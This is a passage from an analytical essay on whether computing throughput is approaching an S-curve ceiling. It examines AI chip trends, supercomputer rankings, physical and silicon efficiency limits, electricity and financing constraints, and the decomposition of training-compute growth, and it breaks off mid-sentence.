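The power budget did not stay fixed either. Borkar called a 1,000-watt chip "unreasonable" in 2007, but Nvidia's B200, an AI processor announced in 2024, can use that much. Core counts also kept rising. The designs that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues found best for ordinary processors typically had fewer than 64 cores, but AMD now sells a workstation chip with 96.

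A shortage of parallel work also caused much of the predicted dark silicon. Eight of the 12 test programs sped up no more than tenfold even with almost unlimited power, because they couldn't keep more cores busy. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues applied their method to ray tracing, a graphics task that splits easily into independent pieces, the best 8-nanometre design had 4,864 cores and only 8% of it was dark. Their main forecast was therefore a poor guide to chips for highly parallel work.

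### A limit on one core

Single-thread speed ran into limits on power and design. Leakage is a lasting physical obstacle for this type of transistor, but how much heat a chip may give off depends on what its buyers will pay to cool it. Such a slowdown does not imply a ceiling for computing as a whole.

It also left other ways to get more computing from the same energy. Borkar and Chien report that circuits built for one task can be 50 to 500 times as energy-efficient as a general-purpose design. In *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Esmaeilzadeh named specialisation as one of the most promising routes and gave graphics processors as an example.

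Throughput also needs power, and the National Research Council warned in 2011 that chips with many cores would reach their own power limits within a few years. But a buyer who needs more throughput can add a second chip with its own power supply and cooling.

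## Is total computing throughput levelling off too?

Total throughput is not levelling off, although some measures of it have slowed. Transistor counts on processors are falling behind Moore's law, and the fastest scientific supercomputers have improved much more slowly since about 2013. But the AI chips sold each quarter still have 2.5 times the total computing power of those sold a year earlier. The table lists growth rates at scales from one chip to the world's entire stock.

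| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Is growth slowing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput per AI chip | since 2015 | 1.6-fold | no clear sign |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 2020–2024 | 1.3-fold | no clear sign |
| Price-performance of AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.5-fold | no, but uneven |
| Fastest computer on the TOP500 list | 2013–2026 | 1.4-fold | yes, from 1.9-fold before 2013 |
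| Leading AI supercomputers | since 2019 | 2.5-fold | no clear sign |
| AI capacity sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | yes, from sixfold in 2023 |
| Installed AI capacity | since 2022 | 3.3-fold | yes, drifting towards 2.5-fold |
| Capacity to run AI agents | latest year | 4.6-fold | too early to tell |

### Transistors and throughput per chip

Koomey wrote in October 2026 that Moore's law is "definitely slowing", based on data through 2025. His graph compares the average number of transistors on each year's processors since 1975 with a line that doubles every two years. The average is a geometric mean, so it can fall behind the line because the largest chips are growing more slowly or because manufacturers are releasing more small ones.

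Graphics processors have kept closer to the old pace, partly because of packaging. By Nvidia's published counts, its P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors and its B200 of 2024 has 208 billion, which is a doubling about every 2.1 years. But the B200 is two pieces of silicon joined in one package. Each piece has 104 billion transistors, so the count per piece doubled every 2.9 years.

Throughput per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Moore's law, a doubling every two years, implies only 1.4-fold a year. Chip designers got the extra growth from better architectures, number formats with fewer bits and more electricity per chip.

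The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, and it draws up to 1,000 watts, compared with 400 for the A100. Together these give a 7.5-fold gain in throughput over four years, or 1.65-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of that gain came from efficiency and the rest from higher power use.

Epoch AI gives two conflicting figures for the long-run growth in energy efficiency. One is 40% a year, which would mean a doubling about every 2.1 years. The other is a doubling every 2.7 years, or 29% a year. Efficiency grew by 32% a year from the A100 to the B200, so the lower figure is probably more accurate. Neither throughput per chip nor efficiency shows an obvious slowdown, though a small one could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of two chips.

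### What a dollar buys

Estimates of annual growth in price-performance range from about 30% to 49%. The low end comes from comparing chips by release date, which shows performance per dollar doubling roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or growing 32% a year. The high end comes from what customers bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, which gives more weight to chips that sold well.

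The growth was uneven. Epoch AI found that price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while Nvidia's H100 dominated sales, and then roughly doubled each year as customers switched to its successor, Blackwell. Anyone measuring in the spring of 2024 would have seen a plateau. Growth over the whole series averaged 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), but because the series begins with a flat stretch and ends just after a jump, that average could overstate growth over the next few years.

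A longer comparison, however, gives the same rate of 49% a year. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, does about 37 times as much work per dollar as the P100 did in 2016. Both chips were Nvidia's best at the time, so the comparison may overstate the trend.

Part of a chip's price is the seller's profit, which can change without any change in technology. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in these data, but the price used for the TPU is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large margin. If more buyers designed their own chips, or if competition cut Nvidia's margin, measured price-performance would jump once and then return to its former growth rate.

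### The slowdown in supercomputers

The TOP500 list, published twice a year since 1993, ranks computers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. The test, High Performance Linpack, uses 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits.

Growth at the top of the list has slowed sharply. The leader did about 60 billion operations per second in June 1993, and China's Tianhe-2 did 33.9 quadrillion in June 2013, so the record grew about 94% a year for two decades. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine, another Chinese machine, led in November 2026 with 2.198 quintillion operations per second (exaflops). That is 65 times as fast as Tianhe-2, but the increase took more than 13 years, at 36% a year. Tianhe-2 was unusually far ahead of its rivals, which makes later growth look slower. Measured from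 Titan, the American machine that led in November 2012, growth was 41% a year, still less than half the earlier rate.

Turnover has also slowed further down the list. Only 27 of the 500 systems in the November 2026 edition were new, the fewest ever. At that rate, replacing the whole list would take more than nine years.

This is limited evidence for an S-curve because the TOP500 covers only machines whose owners run the test and submit the result, and most of the largest AI data centres are absent. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the low turnover to AI data centres, which are taking up the new hardware.

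The listed systems are now small compared with the largest AI data centres. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, contains about 44,000 of AMD's MI300A chips, each roughly equal to one H100 in AI arithmetic. Colossus 1, the AI data centre that xAI opened in 2024, started with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, which means it has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Two years is a short period for a trend, but leading AI supercomputers had already been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2019.

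The 64-bit Linpack test also leaves out much of what newer machines can do. El Capitan reaches 1.809 exaflops on it and 16.7 on a version that does most of the arithmetic with shorter numbers and then corrects the answer, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian account of the November list. Chip designers have put most of their effort into speeding up arithmetic on shorter numbers because AI needs little more precision than they provide.

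### Adding up the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* adds different chips together by converting each into H100-equivalents, based on its peak 8-bit operations per second. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total.

About 16 million of these chips were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. A constant delay lowers the number running at any date but doesn't change the growth rate, as long as growth is steady.

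Epoch AI estimates that installed capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Some of that growth may come from better coverage, because the underlying sales table lists no chips from Amazon, AMD or Huawei before 2024. These three companies supplied a quarter of the capacity added in the first three months of that year. The capacity added per quarter by Nvidia and Google alone grew 2.6-fold between the third quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2024.

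The earlier surge was real, though. Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100-family chips in the first quarter of 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and about 422,000 in the fourth. These chips account for most of the rise in additions that year.

Growth hasn't been smooth since then either. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments of TPU capacity in a single quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. Those 2 million H100-equivalents are more than twice the capacity that all the companies in the sales table combined added in the first quarter of 2024.

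### Why the total slows down after a surge

Installed capacity is a stock, like the water in a bath, and new chips are the flow from the tap. The growth of the stock in any year depends on how large the new flow is compared with what is already there:

growth factor = 1 + additions this year / stock at the start of the year

If additions grow by the same factor g every year, the stock eventually grows by g a year as well. If the stock has been growing faster than that, its growth must therefore slow, even though additions keep growing at the same rate.

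The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13.3 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were sold that year. The table projects the stock forward under two assumptions, either that annual additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year or that they stay at their 2025 level. Both projections ignore the retirement of old chips.

| Year | Stock if additions grow 2.5-fold (millions) | Growth | Stock if additions stay flat (millions) | Growth |
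|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 3.00-fold | 20 | 3.00-fold |
| 2026 | 53 | 2.67-fold | 33 | 1.67-fold |
| 2027 | 137 | 2.56-fold | 47 | 1.40-fold |
| 2028 | 345 | 2.52-fold | 60 | 1.29-fold |
| 2029 | 866 | 2.51-fold | 73 | 1.22-fold |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. In the first case, the gap between the growth factor and 2.5 more than halves each year and has almost vanished by 2028. On a logarithmic graph, the curve bends for a few years and then becomes a straight line. Someone who saw only 2025 to 2027 might mistake the bend for the start of a plateau.

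Retiring old chips makes little difference to the total stock while growth is fast. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than five years old make up about 1% of the stock. If additions stay flat, however, retirements eventually equal additions, and with a working life of five years the stock would level off at five years' sales, about 67 million H100-equivalents.

### The bend of an S-curve or the end of a surge?

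Later sales rule out a logistic curve for additions, even though the fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth looks like the bend of one. In the exponential formula, that fall corresponds to a drop in the rate r from 1.79 to 0.92, or about half. On a logistic curve, additions could then at most have doubled, but they rose about tenfold between early 2024 and mid-2026.

The record fits a surge that ended better than it fits a levelling off. Before 2023, growth was about as fast as it is now. Epoch AI estimates that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and the leading AI supercomputers grew at a similar pace. Both series overlap with the surge, so they may somewhat overstate earlier growth, but neither gives any sign that growth is now below its earlier norm.

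The surge may be an anomaly on top of an underlying S-curve, but that would put the ceiling further away. If the growth rate on a logistic curve has fallen by less than a tenth, the ceiling is more than ten times current capacity.

The best evidence for the S-curve is the possible slowdown since 2024, which is not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between chip generations. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no sales of it by the end of its quarter in July 2026. If growth doesn't recover once Rubin chips sell in volume, such a pause will no longer explain the slowdown.

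### Money and better chips

Epoch AI's quarterly data on chip sales separate the effect of higher spending from the effect of better chips more exactly than total capital spending does. The quarterly figures add up to chip spending of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant 2025 dollars.

| Growth in | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
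| Performance per dollar | 1.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Capacity bought | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

Higher spending accounted for most of the growth in 2024, when price-performance was almost flat. In 2025 spending grew much more slowly, but better chips made up for most of that slowdown. Over the two years, spending went through about 2.3 doublings and price-performance about 1.2, so spending accounts for roughly two-thirds of the growth.

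The split is similar for the leading AI supercomputers over a longer period. According to Epoch AI, their performance doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months. At those rates, cost doubles nine times for every 13 doublings in performance, so larger budgets account for about 70% of the growth. The rest comes from performance per dollar, which rose about 33% a year, close to the estimate based on release dates.

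Spending has since sped up again. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the combined capital expenditure of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, an average rise of about 33% a year. It is projected to double to more than $800 billion in 2026. That would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they can't pay for much more growth of this kind from their own income.

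This dependence on spending is the strongest reason to doubt that 2.5-fold growth will last. If spending on chips stayed at its current level, the computing capacity added each year would grow only as fast as price-performance, by 30% to 49% a year, and growth in the total stock would gradually slow to the same rate. That is much slower than today, but still exponential and several times faster than the growth in single-thread speed.

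Electricity use also rises with spending. Performance per watt and performance per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar spent on AI chips adds roughly as many watts of demand as it did before. Better chips therefore don't reduce the load on the power grid while spending keeps rising.

### How much came from shorter numbers

Some of the improvement in AI chips comes from using lower-precision arithmetic. Halving the bits used for each number roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4 as they learned to train and run models with less precision.

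A comparison of the GB300 with the P100 shows how much shorter numbers add to throughput. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it operates on, so halving the length of the numbers and doing twice as many operations leaves the result unchanged. The GB300 is about 200 times as powerful as the P100 on this measure, a gain of 1.8-fold a year. But the P100's fastest format had 16 bits and the GB300's has 4, so the GB300 does about 800 times as many operations per second, a gain of 2.1-fold a year. Shorter numbers account for two of the nearly ten doublings in operations per second, or about a fifth of the growth.

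The number of bits used per number can't be halved many more times. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and another three would leave half a bit. Epoch AI considers most of the easy gains used up by 2025. This part of computing growth does have a nearby ceiling. On the figures for these two chips, losing these gains would lower growth per chip from 2.1-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

The choice of unit also affects estimates of the current trend. The price-performance data imply that purchased computing capacity grew 3.1-fold in 2025, while a count of H100-equivalents gives 2.7-fold. The estimates probably differ because H100-equivalents count only 8-bit operations, whereas the price-performance series also includes the speed of Blackwell chips at 4 bits.

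### When operations per second miss the gain

Peak operations per second can also understate progress. Agentic inference means running a trained model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools such as a web browser. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

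A chip running an agent spends much of its time fetching data from memory and exchanging it with other chips. Faster memory, better connections and better software can therefore raise its output without increasing its rated operations per second. For this reason, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, present the Inference Performance Index as a better measure. Li's estimate combines this index with chip sales.

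One year of data isn't enough to tell whether the gain is speeding up or slowing down. Improvements of this kind may also run out once memory and connections no longer limit the chips. For now, a forecast based on operations per second alone would underestimate how fast the supply of AI work is growing.

### Fast and slow lanes

The gap between AI chips and ordinary processors may widen further. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argue that computing is splitting into a fast lane for tasks that have specialised chips and a slow lane for everything else.

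For decades, almost everyone used the same general-purpose processors. Their sales paid for the next generation, which attracted more buyers. Specialised chips had trouble competing because general processors soon caught up. In the 1990s, single-thread speed grew 52% a year, so a specialised chip that was twice as fast lost its lead in 1.7 years. Single-thread speed now grows 9% a year, so the same lead lasts eight years, which leaves far more time to recover the cost of designing the chip.

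Thompson and Spanuth calculate that when general processors improved by 48% a year, a specialized chip 100 times as fast had to sell about 83,000 units to pay for itself. At 8% a year, it has to sell only about 15,000. As more large users switch to specialized chips, general processors lose the sales that funded their development. They then improve even more slowly, which gives more users a reason to switch.

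Tasks gain most from specialised chips if they consist of many similar calculations that can run in parallel, need little data from memory for each calculation and can use low-precision numbers. Machine learning fits this description well. Tasks that gain little from specialised chips, or have too few users to justify a new one, stay on general-purpose chips, which improve more slowly.

Supercomputers, for example, have improved slowly on less suitable work. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test fetches much more from memory than Linpack does. LineShine leads this ranking too, but its score of 22 quadrillion operations per second is 1% of its Linpack score. Japan's Fugaku reached 16 quadrillion in 2020, so the record has since risen by less than 6% a year, more slowly than single-thread speed.

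A weakness of the theory as an explanation of continuing growth is that moving a task from a general processor to a specialised one brings a large gain only once. After that, specialised chips, like general ones, depend on better transistors and on buyers willing to pay for the next design. AI chips have still kept improving for a decade after machine learning made the switch, partly because the market became large enough to finance a new generation every year or two.

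A split also makes the growth rate of "all computing" hard to interpret. Suppose that 90% of capacity is in the slow lane and grows 10% a year, while the other 10% is in the fast lane and grows 2.5-fold a year. The total grows 24% in the first year and 115% in the fifth, although neither lane has sped up, because the fast lane makes up a growing share of the total. A slowdown in the fast lane would then reduce the total's growth rate just as quickly, even if ordinary processors kept growing at 10% a year.

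## What could stop throughput from growing, and when?

Limited funding will probably slow the growth of throughput before anything else, perhaps by the end of the decade. Silicon chips have about two decades of efficiency gains left at the recent pace, and the laws of physics allow far more. An S-curve forecast needs one value for its ceiling, but the candidate values differ by more than 20 powers of ten.

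### Limits set by physics

Energy limits how fast anything can compute. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can carry out at most 2E/πħ logical operations per second, where ħ is a constant of nature, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this rule to an "ultimate laptop", one kilogram of matter that uses its entire mass as energy for computing. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is

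2 × 9 × 10¹⁶ / (π × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, equivalent to 20 million H100s, can together do about 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second. Even if each of these counts as a thousand logical operations, Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop would be 10²⁵ times as fast. If the chips' total throughput grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take more than 60 years to match the laptop's.

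Nobody knows how to build a computer that reaches the limit Lloyd described, and he warned that engineers may never do so. The limit is the same for serial and parallel computers, because dividing the energy among more logic gates makes each gate proportionally slower.

Heat sets a much nearer limit. By Landauer's principle, a computer must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit of information it erases, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 16-bit operation, which is 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

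That comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because one arithmetic operation erases many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives figures that imply a bare 16-bit multiplier switches about 480 transistors per operation. If each switch erases one bit, the gap shrinks to about 500,000-fold. Storing a bit reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, which reduces the gap further, to between 5,000-fold and 50,000-fold.

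Landauer's principle sets a minimum heat only for operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, while a NOT gate loses none because its output reveals its input. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can perform any computation using only reversible operations, so in theory it could avoid this heat.

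Present chips throw away most of the electrical energy stored in a transistor each time it switches. Recovering it would require a very different design, known as reversible computing, which few people have worked on. In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), an interview by the AI research institute MIRI, DeBenedictis said he knew of no one with funding for it.

### How much efficiency silicon has left

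Ho and colleagues leave reversible computing aside and ask how efficient an ordinary silicon chip could become. They add up the energy that one 4-bit operation needs to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = N × (energy per switch + C × L × V²)

N is the number of transistors switched, C the capacitance per metre of wire, L the length of wire per transistor and V the supply voltage. The table compares their estimates for today's chips with the range they consider possible at the limit.

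| Quantity | Today | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to switch a transistor or gate (joules) | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Capacitance of wire (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Wire per transistor (nanometres) | about 240 | 12.5 to 190 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | about 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut the energy lost in wires 49-fold. In theory, transistors can work at 0.036 volts, but a transistor that is on would then carry only about four times as much current as one that is off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved.

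Leakage, which stopped the voltage cuts of the 2000s, matters less in this estimate. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older, flat design would leak 520 watts, about as much power as an H100 uses in total. The same number of FinFETs, a newer design with a raised channel, would leak about 0.01 watts.

Ho and colleagues draw random values from the ranges and get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They convert this to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves. One standard deviation either way gives a range from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

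The energy efficiency of AI chips improved by about 28% a year from 2010 to 2024. At that pace, chips would become 207 times as efficient as the H100, launched in 2022, by about 2044, with a one-standard-deviation range of 2037 to 2050.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips have already closed a little of that gap. At roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and 1,000 watts, they are about 1.7 times as efficient as the H100, which leaves them about 120-fold short of the estimated limit. With 4-bit numbers they do about 10¹³ operations per joule, still nearly 500-fold short of the limit for that format. The two gaps differ because Ho and colleagues assume that going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy per operation 16-fold, while on Blackwell it falls only about fourfold.

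A limit on efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. A chip 207 times as efficient would need about $15 of electricity for the same work. So even if such chips were free, computing per dollar could rise only about 2,200-fold unless electricity became cheaper. This does not cap total throughput, though.

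### Epoch AI's model of graphics processors

The forecast of a plateau between 2027 and 2035 comes from a model that Epoch AI published in 2022. Epoch AI fitted the model to 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, and found that two features, transistor size and the number of cores, explained almost all the growth in performance. It then extended both trends until each reached a limit.

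Transistors can shrink only to roughly 0.7 to 3 nanometres, a few silicon atoms across. Cores can shrink only until they have the fewest transistors that a useful core needs. The smallest cores in the data had about 600,000 transistors, and the smallest in chips used for machine learning had 2.4 million.

In a thousand simulations, transistors stopped shrinking around 2030 in the median case, and the number of cores stopped growing around 2033. Performance then levelled off between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. The model includes no other way to raise performance, so the plateau follows from its assumptions, not from a pattern in the data.

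The data showed no sign of a bend, as none of the curved trends Epoch AI tried fitted noticeably better than a steady exponential. The projected path also differs from a logistic curve, because growth continues at a steady percentage rate, slows abruptly at the first limit and stops at the second.

Chips on sale in 2026 can't yet confirm or refute the forecast. The leading ones do around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at the bottom of the projected range. But the model leaves out tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. With them, Blackwell chips already exceed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, and the GB300 reaches 1.5 × 10¹⁶ at 4 bits. A plateau in the quantity that Epoch AI modelled would therefore be weak evidence of how fast AI chips can run.

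The slowdown might also begin earlier and be more gradual. In the model, transistors keep shrinking at their historical pace until they reach the limit. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 industry roadmap projecting that the spacing between transistor gates will fall only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If spacing fell by the same proportion in both directions, a chip of a given size would hold just 1.6 times as many transistors.

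### Ways round smaller transistors

Designers can stack layers of transistors, which the GPU model doesn't account for. The writer Veedrac, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that transistor density could still increase 20-fold to 100-fold, depending largely on whether stacking works. Stacking saves some energy by shortening the wires between circuits. But it also concentrates the heat from several layers in the area of one, so its benefit depends on further gains in efficiency.

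New kinds of device could avoid the limits of silicon transistors. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2020) names quantum computers, carbon nanotubes and photonics, which computes with light, but warns that they may take a while to mature. A forecast that ends in 2030 therefore can't safely rely on any of them.

Specialised designs can still save many transistors. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock tick, while a bare multiplier needs only about 4,800. If a third of the chip serves this arithmetic, control circuits and other overhead increase the number of transistors about tenfold. Removing that overhead would make the chip less flexible. The saving is already part of the 207-fold total, because the most efficient chips that Ho and colleagues consider have almost no overhead.

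Software could provide gains without any change to the chips. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argues that the best prospects for gains after transistors stop shrinking are better software, better algorithms and simpler hardware designs. Its best-known example is a short Python program that multiplies two large matrices. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, rewriting the program in C makes it 47 times as fast as the original, and tuning it fully to the processor makes it 62,806 times as fast.

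Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, gives timings for a later run of the same exercise, with matrices of 4,096 rows and columns.

| Version | Time (seconds) | Speed-up over Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 18 |
| C with loops reordered | 178 | 118 |
| The same, with compiler optimisation | 55 | 385 |

Changing the order of the loops makes the program 6.5 times as fast with the same arithmetic, because the program then reads memory in an order that suits the caches. Even the last version in the table reaches only 0.3% of the processor's peak speed, which leaves room for much larger gains.

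AI companies can't expect gains of that size, because they have already tuned their code. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared a model of AI chips with 111 test runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. Perfect code would raise these speeds by factors of about 1.5 and 3.3. Larger savings would have to come from algorithms that need fewer operations. *There’s Plenty of Room at the Top* says such gains will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", so they are a poor substitute for a steady trend.

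### Electricity, chips and time to build

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, training runs in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. The table shows the largest run that each resource could support by then.

| Resource | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
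| Electricity at several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| AI chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that electricity would run short first, followed by chips. Its estimates of these limits vary widely, but fast growth narrows the range of dates at which they would be reached. For chips, the highest estimate is 50 times the lowest, and training compute that grows fivefold a year would go from one to the other in about two and a half years.

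Power demand grows more slowly than training compute. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model with 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again and training runs to last three times as long. The larger run would therefore need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts. That is a little over 1% of average US electricity generation, but several times what the largest industrial sites use.

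Progress since then makes the forecast look reasonable. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts, and that OpenAI expects more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, Meta's Hyperion data centre should have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If the whole site then trained one model for nine months at a third of its peak 8-bit speed, it would perform about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than a quarter of the 2030 figure.

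But construction takes time. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and at the current rate training compute grows almost 30-fold in that time. Large power stations take longer, about five years for the most recent US plants above 3 gigawatts. Disputes can add delay. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that the deal would let Amazon avoid paying its share of grid costs.

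These delays limit how fast capacity can grow, but they don't determine its eventual size. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips. A company willing to pay that much could add gas or solar power within three to five years.

Chips and memory were already scarce in 2026. According to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, the price of renting an H100 rose by around 30% in a few months, although the chip was four years old. All three large makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, had sold most of their supply for the year.

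The shortage may get worse. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. For short requests, Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion per second. Even at the high estimate of demand, capacity was five times what was needed, but at those growth rates that surplus would disappear in about 18 months. For very long requests, the same chips could produce only 500 million tokens per second, so demand may already exceed supply.

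The demand figures are rough, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind them are. A shortage would also be weak evidence for a ceiling, because it raises prices and so gives manufacturers a reason to build more factories. Those factories take years to open, and anyone who fits an S-curve in the meantime could mistake a temporary slowdown for a permanent limit.

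### Who can pay

Spending is the most immediate constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the two largest independent AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Their computing power can therefore grow faster than the world's for a while, as they take a larger share. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

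After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. Spending on AI chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth, even as chips improve. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Anthropic's spending on computing points to the same period. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, it is growing fourfold a year and reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Three more years at that pace would bring it to about $2.6 trillion a year, more than twice what the entire industry is spending now.

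Until then, borrowing can cover much of the cost. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Another $15.2 billion will pay for data centres at five sites. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, partly because Anthropic arranged much of this debt before its revenue surged in 2026.

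The terms show how much the lenders relied on other companies. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, backs $30 billion of the TPU debt, most of it at 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without its backing carries 8.5% interest, partly because those lenders are repaid last. Google similarly supports the data-centre loans. Both companies profit from the boom, so a slump in demand for AI would hurt them just when lenders needed their support, although Google has plenty of other income.

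The Information is less optimistic and describes capital as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that one gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and a projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Building that much would cost about $7 trillion. The two views are compatible if lenders can finance tens of billions of dollars today but not trillions a few years from now.

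### What remains when spending stops growing

The compute for a training run is the product of three factors:

training compute = cost of the chips × throughput per dollar × length of the run

Training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Throughput per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and Epoch AI finds that training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. Dividing fivefold by these two rates leaves growth of about 2.4-fold a year in the cost of the chips used. Multiplying this by the growth in run length gives growth of about 3.4-fold a year in the cost of a training run, which is close to a separate estimate of 3.5-fold, although the periods differ slightly.

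On a logarithmic scale, more expensive clusters therefore account for about 54% of the growth, better price-performance for 25% and longer runs for 21%. Epoch AI also split the growth since 2018 by chip count instead of cost. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of training 1.53-fold.

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose these together improve at a rate g, and a run of length d keeps the chips and methods it started with. The useful work it completes by a given date is then proportional to

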